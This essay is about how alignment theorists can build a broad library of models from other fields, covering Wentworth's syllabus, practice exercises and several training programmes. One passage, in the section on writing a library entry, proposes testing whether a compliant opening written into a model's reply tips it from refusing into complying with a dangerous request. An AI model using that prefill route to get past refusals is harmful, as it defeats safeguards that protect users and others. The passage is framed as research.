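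### What the recommended subjects provide

The *Study Guide* covers roughly what a science student would learn in a demanding degree, followed by an imaginary degree in alignment. The table gives Wentworth's main reasons for the most important subjects.

| Subject | What a theorist gets from it |
|---|---|
| Linear algebra | The basic way to describe anything with many dimensions |
| Mechanics and differential equations | A starting point for modelling almost anything that changes over time |
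| Convex optimisation | Ways to find the best option under constraints |
| Probability and causality | A language for turning hunches about the world into models |
| Information theory | Mathematics for intuitions, especially about agents |
| Statistical mechanics | Another view of probability, applied to everyday physical systems |
| Algorithms | A sense of which problems are easy and which are hard |
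| Numerical methods | General lessons about modelling that people tend to learn only by writing simulations |
| Machine learning | Evidence about agency from current AI systems |
| Biology | Evidence about agents that evolved |
| Economics and game theory | Evidence about agents, and ready-made mathematical models of them |
| Control theory | Models of systems that hold something steady |
| Dynamical systems | An understanding of chaos, which is central to Wentworth's work on abstraction |

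He says a machine learning course should have students build as much as possible from scratch, because a theorist gains almost nothing from learning to call ready-made functions. For economics, he suggests an exercise he calls the N Economists Problem. Each of *N* economists has a basket of goods and a utility function, and the student has to work out who ends up with what after they trade. The earlier example of two traders with Apple and Google shares was a case with *N* = 2. Students can look up the method in a graduate textbook, or they can learn convex optimisation and work it out themselves, which takes much longer.

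Wentworth lists another twenty or so subjects, including circuits, robotics, fluid mechanics and financial mathematics, in a separate section because he finds them useful for hard problems in general but less useful for alignment. Someone short of time can leave these until they are working on a problem that requires them.

Readers quickly suggested fields missing from the list, including cryptography, logic, the study of random processes over time, and algorithmic information theory, which measures data by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Wentworth had read a standard textbook on algorithmic information theory early on but forgot to include it. The reader who reported back after four years added category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. The syllabus is therefore best seen as one researcher's recollection of what helped him, which he typed in about eight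 hours.

### The dispute over pure mathematics

One commenter objected that the *Study Guide* leaves out what they called the three big areas of modern mathematics: analysis (the rigorous theory behind calculus), abstract algebra (the general study of operations such as addition and multiplication), and topology (the study of properties that stretching doesn't change). The commenter thinks even people with purely practical interests should learn them.

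Wentworth replied that these were the sort of prerequisites he recommends skipping. He wrote that introductory courses in them spend a lot of time on fairly boring material, and that later courses usually review the useful parts. The commenter pointed out that at almost any university these are among the hardest undergraduate courses, not introductions. Wentworth conceded that Harvey Mudd was probably unusual, since its mathematics students took analysis and abstract algebra around the end of their second year. He suggested that students elsewhere could jump straight to graduate courses.

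The reader who kept only a few ideas from pure mathematics gave the best defence of abstract algebra, ranking it next after calculus and linear algebra, or perhaps after convex analysis. One of the ideas this reader kept is "generated by". The collection generated by certain things consists of those things and everything you can make from them by allowed operations. In Proset, for example, any two winning groups combine to make another, so if row reduction leaves three unknowns free, three well-chosen winning groups generate all seven in the cards. The reader admits that linear algebra teaches this idea too.

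Pure mathematics courses also teach students to write proofs. Wentworth says alignment theorists definitely need to be comfortable doing this, and that universities often teach it in a first analysis course that is otherwise mostly useless. Another commenter thinks analysis is a good place to learn proof writing because students can review calculus at the same time.

Wentworth's advice seems right for someone who can already write proofs, since they can wait until a problem requires more pure mathematics. Someone who has never written a proof needs a proof-based course anyway, and abstract algebra is a good choice because it also teaches a few widely useful ideas. Those ideas, rather than the theorems, are most of what a theorist would want from the course.

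### Decide how far to go

How deeply a student should study a field depends on how they plan to use it. Wentworth lists six uses, including learning enough jargon to talk to specialists and learning enough about the field to tell an expert from a quack. The three uses in the table cover most of a theorist's decisions.

| Intended use | Wentworth's example | Stop when you can | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
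| Direct tool | Programming | Solve new problems unaided and check the answers another way | 150 |
| Rough estimates | Introductory fluid mechanics | Predict unfamiliar quantities to within a factor of ten | 50 |
| Awareness of pitfalls | Introductory statistics | Name the common mistakes and recognise when a task is probably impossible | 10 |

*(The stopping tests and hours are illustrative.)*

Programs are good for practising rough estimates, because you can run one and see at once whether you were right. Wentworth's trainees assumed that a computer does a billion steps a second. Suppose a program compares every item in one list of 10,000 with every item in another. That makes 100 million comparisons, and at ten steps each the program should take about a second. With a million items in each list, the program makes a trillion comparisons and should take nearly three hours. A student whose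 estimates are consistently within a factor of ten of the actual time can move on to another subject.

A student needs only a light acquaintance with a field until one of its models seems to fit an important problem. The student should then learn the model's assumptions properly, because overlooking assumptions caused most of the trouble when alignment theorists borrowed models. Students can stop reading once they pass the test for their intended use, but they need to read more if they can't give one concrete example of a model.

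### Start with concrete examples

In 2021 Wentworth took on an apprentice, partly to test his ideas about training people, as he explained in *The Apprentice Experiment*. They did exercises on frames early on, but he later decided that they should have practised with concrete examples first. He thinks people with this skill get far more out of technical study.

In an exercise from Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022), a student reads the summary of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and, after every sentence, invents a specific example of what it might be about. A partner complains whenever the example is too vague. Wentworth reports that almost nobody complains enough.

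A later group started with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If you move the points of a disc continuously to places within the same disc, at least one point ends up where it started. For example, if you rotate the disc, the centre stays put, and if you squash everything onto one spot, that spot stays put. But if you cut a hole in the middle and rotate what remains, every point moves. The theorem depends on the disc having no hole, which is easy to forget if all you remember is that some point always stays fixed.

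### Practise spotting a frame

The *Framing Practicum* has exercises on eleven frames, including turnover time, comparative advantage and incentives. Usually, the student spends 15 to 30 minutes finding three examples of the frame that don't resemble any they have seen before. The examples needn't be good. For each one, the student then uses the frame to work out what to pay attention to and what to ignore.

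Wentworth suggests that this exercise might work because it is direct practice at noticing a model in new places, and because unusual examples make the student think about which parts of the idea are essential. It also stays difficult as the student improves, since they have to find stranger examples once they have used the obvious ones.

One of the eleven frames is bistability, in which a system has two resting places, while the marble has one.

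| Example | What holds each state in place | Pay attention to | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side of an escalator where people stand | Newcomers copy the crowd | Anything that makes most people switch at once | A few visitors on the wrong side |
| A shallow lake that is either clear or murky | Plants hold down the mud and keep the water clear, while algae block the light that plants need | Fertiliser from nearby farms | Mud stirred up by one storm |
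| A bank that is either calm or facing a run | Depositors tend to do what they expect other depositors to do | Deposit insurance, and rumours that reach most customers | An ordinary day's withdrawals |

A little mathematics makes the first example precise. Let *x* be the share of people who stand on the right, and suppose that it changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *r* · *x*(1 − *x*)(*x* − ½)

where *r* is how quickly people copy each other. Nothing changes if *x* is 0, ½ or 1, but at ½ the smallest push sends the crowd one way or the other. If a coach party reduces *x* from 1 to 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.042*r*, so *x* rises and the custom recovers. If something reduces *x* to 0.4, the right-hand side is −0.024*r*, and everybody ends up on the left. Sweden faced a similar problem in 1967, when it changed from driving on the left to driving on the right. It switched the whole country overnight,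 since drivers could hardly have changed over one at a time.

Some examples only appear to fit. People fall into separate blood groups, for instance, but nobody drifts away from their group and gets pushed back to it. The student should reject an example if they can't say what holds the system in each state.

### Start from the problem

Research usually begins with a problem, not a model, so Wentworth also suggests describing a problem in everyday language and asking which keywords you would search for. Suppose a hospital has one scanner, patients arrive at random, and waits become much longer when the scanner is busy 90 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. The keywords to search for are "queueing theory". In the theory's simplest model, if the scanner is busy a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the length of a scan. The average wait is four scan lengths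 at 80 percent, nine at 90 percent and nineteen at 95 percent.

A language model can answer many questions like this immediately, but students can still practise on them by writing down their own keywords before checking the model's answer. This gives them quick feedback, which is hard to get on an unsolved problem.

In a fault-finding question, the student is given a solution and has to find what is wrong with it. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of an AI system's harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones, and its designers conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. A student who has taken one statistics course should think to ask how common harmful actions are.

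Other questions describe a malfunction and ask for the likely cause and the next test. For example, a question might describe a shower that keeps swinging between hot and cold. The person is probably turning the tap too far each time because the water takes several seconds to respond. To test this, they could make smaller adjustments and wait longer between them. If the swings continue, the boiler may be at fault.

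### Write a complete entry

A library entry should be short enough to reread in a minute. The one for bistability might look like this.

- **Trigger:** A quantity could take any value but nearly always sits near one of two.
- **Questions:** What holds the system in each state? How big a push would move it from one to the other? Has anything changed the size of the push needed?
- **Approximations:** Record only which state the system is in, and ignore pushes that are too small to move it across. If random noise does the pushing, the average wait for an accidental switch grows roughly as *e*^(*h*/*n*), where *h* is the height of the barrier between the states and *n* is the strength of the noise. Raising *h*/*n* from 5 to 10 makes the wait about 150 times longer.
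- **Conditions of failure:** The two clusters may be two different kinds of system. A slow change in conditions may remove one of the states altogether. The formula for the wait doesn't apply if somebody is choosing the pushes on purpose.
- **Unlike cases:** Escalators, lakes and banks.

The last line is there because people recognise a model more readily after comparing several cases of it.

Suppose a theorist tries this entry on an AI system that almost always either refuses a dangerous request completely or complies completely. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so a few compliant words might make further compliance more likely. To test this, the theorist could write a compliant opening for the reply and see how often the system goes back to refusing. If it does so after a short opening but not after a long one, bistability may be a useful frame. According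 to the entry, a system that rarely complies by accident might still comply when a user searches for the right opening.

The line about slow changes matters because a model can stop applying after a tiny change in conditions. AllAmericanBreakfast, a LessWrong writer, contributed a *Framing Practicum* exercise on semistable equilibrium, a resting point that attracts a system from one side and repels it on the other. A simple example is d*x*/d*t* = *a* + *x*² with *a* exactly zero. Changing *a* to −0.01 gives two resting points, a stable one at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1, while changing it to +0.01 gives none. Wentworth commented that, for this reason, the textbook version should basically never occur in real life.

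AllAmericanBreakfast answered that a slow system could still spend a long time near the point. The equation supports this, since a system takes about 31 units of time to pass through with *a* = 0.01 and about 314 with *a* = 0.0001. So the frame is useful for systems that linger near the point, even though almost none stop there permanently. Readers who tried the exercise suggested meteors, nuclear deterrence and an evening spent browsing a video game collection. One admitted that some of these didn't really fit. Wentworth still gave AllAmericanBreakfast $40 for the post because he found the idea so unfamiliar, and said he would have paid $10 more for a better name and a definition that fitted the examples more cleanly. Examples that don't fit the definition are a sign that the entry's trigger is too loose.

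### Thinkhaven

*Thinkhaven*, an April 2026 proposal by the LessWrong writer Raemon, would train people to keep having new and useful thoughts. It varies the format of Inkhaven, a programme in which people publish a blog post every day for 30 days. Thinkhaven's participants would publish a 500-word research journal entry every day, including at least one new question, and a 2,500-word essay every two weeks. Mentors would have different styles of thinking. For example, one would work on confusing problems the way Wentworth does, and another would read widely in an unfamiliar field and look for conclusions its specialists had missed.

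Most of Wentworth's exercises start from a model and look for places to use it, whereas Thinkhaven starts from a question. Raemon gives the example of someone who worries that alignment researchers get little feedback on whether their ideas work. That person might ask which other fields have had this problem and how they dealt with it, then spend a day reading about how people in those fields passed on good judgement. This is close to what a theorist needs to do, but a participant could spend the whole month without learning any technical models, so it would suit someone who already has a library better than someone starting one.

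Raemon had tried the format for a week, and a friend had tested it too, but nobody had yet run it as a programme. Raemon found a week too short to write a substantial essay on a new idea. A commenter asked whether the skill would last. Raemon was confident that people can learn it, but compared a month of practice to a fitness camp, whose benefits fade if you go back to a desk job and stop exercising. Another commenter expected compulsory writing to produce a lot of poor work, which Raemon thought was fine as long as people also produced good work.

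During the trial week, Raemon looked into how people invented the artificial neuron and other forerunners of today's language models. Raemon concluded that many innovations combine existing ideas in fairly simple ways, but need someone who understands those ideas very deeply. This impression comes from only a week's reading, but it is another reason to learn a few fields well.

### A plan for one year

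Wentworth spent five or six years on the syllabus, including four years of college. A reader who was about to quit a job to study full time guessed that people could go twice as fast on their own. Wentworth thought this plausible for some people but not for most.

Someone with a technical degree can find out in a year whether this kind of study suits them. The plan below assumes 20 hours a week for 48 weeks, a total of 960 hours, and uses the hours from the earlier table.

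| Quarter | New subjects | Recognition exercises | Trying models on the problem list | Writing and projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One as a tool, two for pitfalls (170 hours) | 30 hours | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| 2 | Three for estimates, two for pitfalls (170 hours) | 30 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 | One as a tool, two for pitfalls (170 hours) | 30 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 4 | Two for estimates, two for pitfalls (120 hours) | 30 hours | 25 hours | 65 hours |

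*(An illustrative plan, not one that anyone has tested.)*

If the student's degree left them weak in linear algebra or probability, that subject should be the first tool. They should choose the second later, from whichever field has come closest to helping with a problem on the list. Fifteen subjects with four models each make 60 models, and trying each model on 15 problems makes 900 pairings. The 75 hours in the plan allow five minutes per pairing. Those hours are about 8 percent of the student's time, a little less than the 10 percent Hamming set aside on Friday afternoons for what he called "great thoughts."

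Nearly all the pairings will fail. If one in 300 gave the student an idea worth a week's work, they would have three such ideas by the end of the year. If no pairing has seemed worth even an hour's work by the end of the second quarter, the student should make the problems more specific or write better examples for each model before starting new subjects. If the student keeps postponing the pairings to finish another textbook, they should drop a subject.

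### Evidence that the exercises work

Wentworth says he has never made heavy use of exercises apart from coursework, and that he designed these to imitate what he naturally did while working on hard problems. He thinks deliberate practice would probably build the same skills faster, but he didn't build his own library this way, so his career isn't evidence either way.

Wentworth's attempts to train other people had mixed results. He wanted his apprentice to practise on a series of hard problems outside alignment, but later wrote that this never properly got going. He partly blamed himself for giving the apprentice so much choice of problems, and thought he should have assigned them at first. Somebody studying alone could ask a more experienced friend to pick the first few. After starting workshops for larger groups in 2022, Wentworth wrote in *MATS Models* that people reported getting a lot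 out of doing them once, but that he had "no idea" how often people should repeat them or whether the skills last.

One participant, Rohan, gave a day-by-day account of the late 2022 programme in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. It met four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. Rohan thought the framing exercise was pretty good but worked much better for some concepts than others. Another exercise was to find a real-world analogy to an alignment proposal. For example, participants could compare a plan for AI systems to debate each other in front of a judge with jury trials, which often reach the wrong verdict. Rohan found this promising, but had trouble finding good analogies for some proposals and learned little without them. Wentworth replied that many of the exercises had probably needed more time, and that people often can't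 tell in advance which ones will help them.

None of these trials compared the participants with similar people who spent the same hours on ordinary study. The closest controlled evidence comes from the experiments in which comparing two cases helped people use an idea in a third. The framing exercise also produces several dissimilar cases of one idea, so it may work for the same reason. But the experimenters chose matching cases, whereas a student working alone may collect bad examples and learn the wrong pattern.

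Wentworth later concluded in *The Field of AI Alignment* that nothing replaces years of technical study. This suggests spending most of the time on the subjects themselves, as the one-year plan does with 630 of its 960 hours. It doesn't show that the exercises are useless, because the late 2022 programme involved only about 24 hours of workshops, and practice at recognising models can't help people who know very few.

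Students can also test themselves by having a friend write twenty problems in everyday language, only some of which fit a model in the student's library. The student would try ten before starting the exercises and the other ten three months later. Even an improvement from four right answers to seven could easily be luck.

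## Whether the breadth has to be in one person

A year of study might give one person a working knowledge of fifteen subjects. Twenty people with doctorates in different fields together know more, and a current language model has been trained on textbooks from almost every field. If alignment theorists can get ideas from other fields through colleagues or software, few of them need to spend years on a broad education.

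### Why a match might need one head

To notice that a model fits a problem, somebody has to know about both. Suppose a theorist wonders why a network keeps a bad habit through further training, and an ecologist in the next building knows a model of lakes that would explain it. They have no reason to discuss the model, because the theorist doesn't know it exists and the ecologist has never heard of the problem.

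Researchers can also share the breadth by talking to each other. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* says it would be better if the forums where alignment researchers publish were more like the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre where experts from different fields discuss the same problems. The essay lists dozens of useful disciplines and notes that the list resembles the one in Wentworth's *Study Guide*, but it rejects his advice to learn them shallowly. It argues that nobody can keep up with more than a handful, so different researchers should each study a few deeply and bring them to joint projects and to reviews of one another's work. The essay also estimates that fewer than ten people in AI safety deeply understand most of the disciplines and treats this as a bad sign, although its own argument implies that nobody could.

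Researchers have found useful ideas by talking to other people. Marcel Grossmann found the geometry Einstein needed, and a Soviet mathematician knew the work that Persi Diaconis had been looking for. But Einstein and Diaconis could both explain what they wanted. An alignment theorist who can't yet state the problem precisely may get no answer, or an answer to a different question.

In the earlier made-up example, one person with shallow knowledge of twenty fields, each with a 2 percent chance of helping, had a 33 percent chance of success. Suppose the theorist instead describes the problem to twenty specialists, each with a 5 percent chance of helping if they understand it.

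| Specialists who understand the problem | Chance that at least one helps |
|---|---|
| All | 64% |
| Half | 40% |
| One in five | 18% |

*(Illustrative numbers, not estimates.)*

The specialists do better than the broad theorist if more than two in five of them understand the problem. Several programmes have tried to help specialists understand it.

### Biologists, philosophers and physicists

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, ran its first summer fellowship in 2022. The organisers chose 20 fellows from 121 applicants and paired them with 14 alignment researchers for 12 weeks. About five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. There were also two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Only four had any technical background in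 AI risk, so the fellows first spent six weeks in a reading group on the subject.

The PIBBSS organisers judged afterwards that between six and ten fellows had made interesting progress. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The organisers were applying for money to run it again, so their verdict deserves some caution, but they also reported clear failures. Fellows published too little during the programme, partly because academic habits led them to aim for papers instead of quick forum posts. The organisers also struggled to attract people from law, political theory and institutional economics.

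By the organisers' account, slightly more than half the projects were about agency, complex systems or minds in general, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Decision theorists and cognitive scientists already ask similar questions, so the fellows could mostly use terms they knew. Projects that applied an outside field to present-day machine learning went less well. To explain a feature of deep learning with evolutionary theory, for example, someone first has to work out which concepts in the two fields correspond, and the organisers found that nobody understood these correspondences well enough. Most of the projects of this kind that succeeded were by fellows who already knew machine learning.

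This supports the argument that one person needs to know both sides. The fellows had three months to question mentors who knew alignment, but that often didn't make up for what they hadn't learned themselves. The evidence isn't conclusive, since only about five fellows worked on foundational projects of this type, and those who knew machine learning may also have been better prepared in other ways.

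*A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* instead criticises PIBBSS for relying too much on analogies with unrelated sciences and too little on theories that apply to AI directly, such as control theory and network theory. A theorem about networks holds for both ant colonies and groups of AI systems if they meet its conditions, but a finding about ant colonies may not hold for AI systems, which are at best similar. An analogy can still suggest an experiment. Matthew Lutz, a fellow the following year who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, tested whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks.

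That second fellowship, in 2023, had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The typical fellow had or was finishing a doctorate, and the average fellow had about three more years of research experience than in 2022. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran it, were considerably more excited about the results. For example, an assistant professor of law wrote a paper on how liability for harm could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. More experienced specialists may have had more to offer, which would fit the evidence on outsiders who know their own field well. But the organisers had also introduced regular project reports and six weeks working together in Prague, so they can't tell which change helped.

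One mentor's experience suggests how conversation can supply a match. The mentor was generally enthusiastic about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability but had no particular project, and needed a specialist to find out where the two fields might be related. The fellow who filled that role came up with several promising ideas, picked one and carried it out. Another fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over one-to-one, and that some may be of no use in interpretability. Someone who had only skimmed neuroscience would have had trouble finding that out.

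### Refine and the search for unusual thinkers

Adam Shimi looked for unusual people instead of unusual fields. From August to October 2022, he ran Refine, a small research incubator at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture (2022) had argued that newcomers to conceptual alignment could get feedback only on a few existing lines of research. Refine aimed to help them develop radically different agendas of their own.

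By that standard, Shimi scored the programme zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't very different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one needed to learn more first. All five said they would highly recommend Refine, and together they published about 25 posts.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi blames the recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also wishes he had started by teaching a detailed model of the alignment problem and asking participants to look for holes in it. Participants learned the model only gradually, so their mentor had to put in what he calls "translation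 effort" to make their ideas relevant. PIBBSS had a similar difficulty, though it had chosen people from a much wider range of fields.

One researcher who discussed the results with Shimi thought he was too harsh. Even a very good programme would seldom produce a new direction, and variations on existing approaches are the most common kind of success. Three months was also too short. Five participants are too few to show whether unusual thinkers can be found this way. But Refine does show that a programme can aim for new ideas and still recruit people who have read the same things.

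### Mathematicians at ILIAD

ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth praised in his post-mortem, first met in Berkeley in August 2024, with about 120 people. Participants could propose and lead their own sessions. Iliad (2024), which organised the conference, also planned tracks on computational mechanics and on singular learning theory, which uses statistics and algebraic geometry to study how neural networks learn. A third track drew on economics, decision theory and logic to study agents. The announced speakers included James Crutchfield, who developed computational mechanics, and Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who had just applied it to transformers.

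A conference like this brings together people who know a model and people who have a problem, but getting them to check each other's work is harder. Iliad took more than eight months to publish nine papers from the first meeting. The organisers had randomly assigned two reviews to everyone who submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise (Iliad, 2025). For the next issue, they planned to match reviewers to papers and pay about $200 for a useful review. They were trying to bridge academia and alignment research. Some academics think alignment researchers reinvent what other fields already know, and some alignment researchers think academics are slow and avoid the hard problems. The organisers see substantial truth in both complaints.

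Iliad's later programmes select for mathematics. It ran a six-week residency with PIBBSS for mathematicians and physicists, then started a month-long course and a three-month fellowship in 2026. The first course, in April, took 16 of 40 applicants and selected mainly for mathematical expertise (Iliad, 2026). These are roughly the people Wentworth wanted the field to recruit. They share a language and so can understand one another quickly, but they have probably taken many of the same courses. Recruiting them raises the share of specialists who understand the problem but somewhat reduces the number of fields represented.

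The month-long course spends one day on each of 20 topics, so students get only a first exposure to each. The materials, which Iliad (2026) published in May, illustrate a familiar risk of that format. According to one passage, any agent that reliably avoids wasteful trades must behave as if it has a utility function. A commenter objected at once that this leaves out agents with incomplete preferences, which theorists had discussed for years. Another module does cover what happens when some of the usual assumptions fail. Publishing the materials let a specialist correct the claim, but a student who attended only that day might have left believing it.

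The AFFINE seminar, another 2026 programme, tried to spread knowledge among its participants. Thirty people spent a month together and used an app to list topics they were willing to explain. They learned mostly from one another, largely at whiteboards, and the organisers concluded that they should schedule even less. Participants rated the effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, though nobody tested whether it had improved. A group like this is partly a way to educate individuals, since each person leaves with some of what the others knew.

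### What language models make cheap

AI assistants have changed execution more than looking things up or recognition. AFFINE notes that models are getting very good at well-specified problems with checkable answers, such as programming and technical mathematics. It quotes Abram Demski, a longtime theorist of agency, who found that a recent version of Claude let him keep making progress in a way earlier versions hadn't. But a theorist who recognises the right model for only one problem in ten will still fail on the other nine, however good the assistant is at execution.

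Looking up a tool is now easy too, which at first helps the case for shallow breadth. Wentworth always relied on people being able to look up the details of a technique they vaguely remembered. Someone who recalls only that a theorem guarantees a fixed point can now describe it and get its name, its conditions and an example where it fails. Summaries tend to leave out what a model assumes, but people can make a habit of asking. They still have to understand the new problem well enough to decide whether the assumptions hold for it.

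Some people take this far enough to suggest that an AI model can supply the background a researcher lacks. In the comments on Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), somebody asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based coursework would be enough for its 2026 programmes. The reply was yes, and "Claude can fill in the rest". It came with a smiley, so it isn't a considered policy, but the joke wouldn't have worked a few years earlier, when language models couldn't plausibly fill such gaps.

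If assistants can also recognise a match that nobody has pointed out, a theorist may not need even the vague memory. The theorist could describe the problem and ask for models from sixty fields in turn. The one-year plan set aside 75 hours for trying 60 models on 15 problems. An assistant could produce a first answer for all 900 pairings in an afternoon, and it wouldn't forget a subject as a person might years after studying it.

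### Whether models find a match nobody has named

The tumour puzzle can't settle this, because a language model's training data includes many textbooks that describe the fortress and the rays. A fair test would use problems written after the model was trained and worded so that they don't reveal the source field. Researchers would give the same problems to broadly educated people and to the model, with no hint that any particular theory applies.

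The unit distance result shows that models can find an unexpected match, at least when the question is precise and a proof can expose a wrong answer. Questions in alignment theory often meet neither condition.

Experiments on research ideas show why checking matters. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported in 2024 that experts in language processing rated a model's research ideas as more novel than ideas by other experts. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, they had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources, spending more than 100 hours on each. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, which eliminated the model's earlier lead. The experiment is weak evidence about how well current models find distant analogies,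 because the ideas stayed within one field and came from a model that is now far out of date. It is stronger evidence about people's judgment, since even experts couldn't tell from a proposal how well it would turn out.

A second concern is that everybody may get the same suggestions. The study of 41 million papers by Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues also found that the use of AI shrank the range of topics scientists studied by about 5 percent, and that scientists engaged less with one another's work. The papers go back to 1980, so much of the AI in them was software for analysing data, which draws people to topics with plenty of data. A chat assistant could have a different effect, but theorists who describe the same problem to the same model in the same words will probably get similar answers. An unusual education is one reason somebody might ask a different question.

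### Less breadth, or better judgement

There is a good case that people now need less breadth. An AI model has a larger library of ideas than any person can build, and even a modest one took Wentworth five or six years. AI is changing so fast that a student who starts the same programme today might finish it to find that models recognise matches better than they do. It could make more sense to learn alignment and one other field well and ask an assistant about the rest. Shallow knowledge is also the easiest kind to replace, because its main use was to let people know there was something to look up.

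AFFINE draws the opposite conclusion. Its organisers expect models to improve fastest at work within an existing frame, because developers can reward right answers there. They therefore expect progress to depend increasingly on people who can find the right questions. They also think it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work you couldn't do yourself. They run a seminar that teaches people to find frames, so they have some interest in this being the scarce skill, but mathematicians have said similar things. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) describes a symposium that spring whose participants included three Fields Medallists and researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind. They roughly agreed that defining the right concepts and deciding which questions matter remain human problems. Most of the famous AI results in mathematics since then have answered questions that people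 had already asked.

Judging the pairings could take a lot of work. Suppose, again for illustration, that three of the 900 pairings are worth pursuing, and that an assistant flags 90 percent of the good ones but also 10 percent of the bad ones. It will flag about 92 pairings, of which fewer than three are good. If a theorist needs two days to reject each bad one, rejecting them all will take more than eight months of full-time work. If the assistant flags only 1 percent of the bad ones, the theorist has about 12 pairings to check. So a small improvement in rejecting bad matches, by either the assistant or the theorist, would help more than a longer list of suggestions.

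Rejecting a match quickly takes a different kind of breadth from the one Wentworth recommends. Somebody who has only heard of bistability can't judge whether an AI assistant's comparison between a neural network and a lake is sound. They need to remember what keeps each of the lake's states stable, and to know enough about training to see whether anything in it has the same effect. As assistants get better at suggesting models from other fields, theorists will probably do better to study fewer fields, each well enough to criticise a proposal.

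Unlike most scientists, alignment theorists may be asking an AI system for ideas about how to tell whether AI systems can be trusted, which is another reason for caution. They can check a proof by computer without trusting the system that wrote it, but no computer can check that a definition of what it means for a network to have a goal is the right one. A theorist who can't think of a rival definition has little to compare it with.
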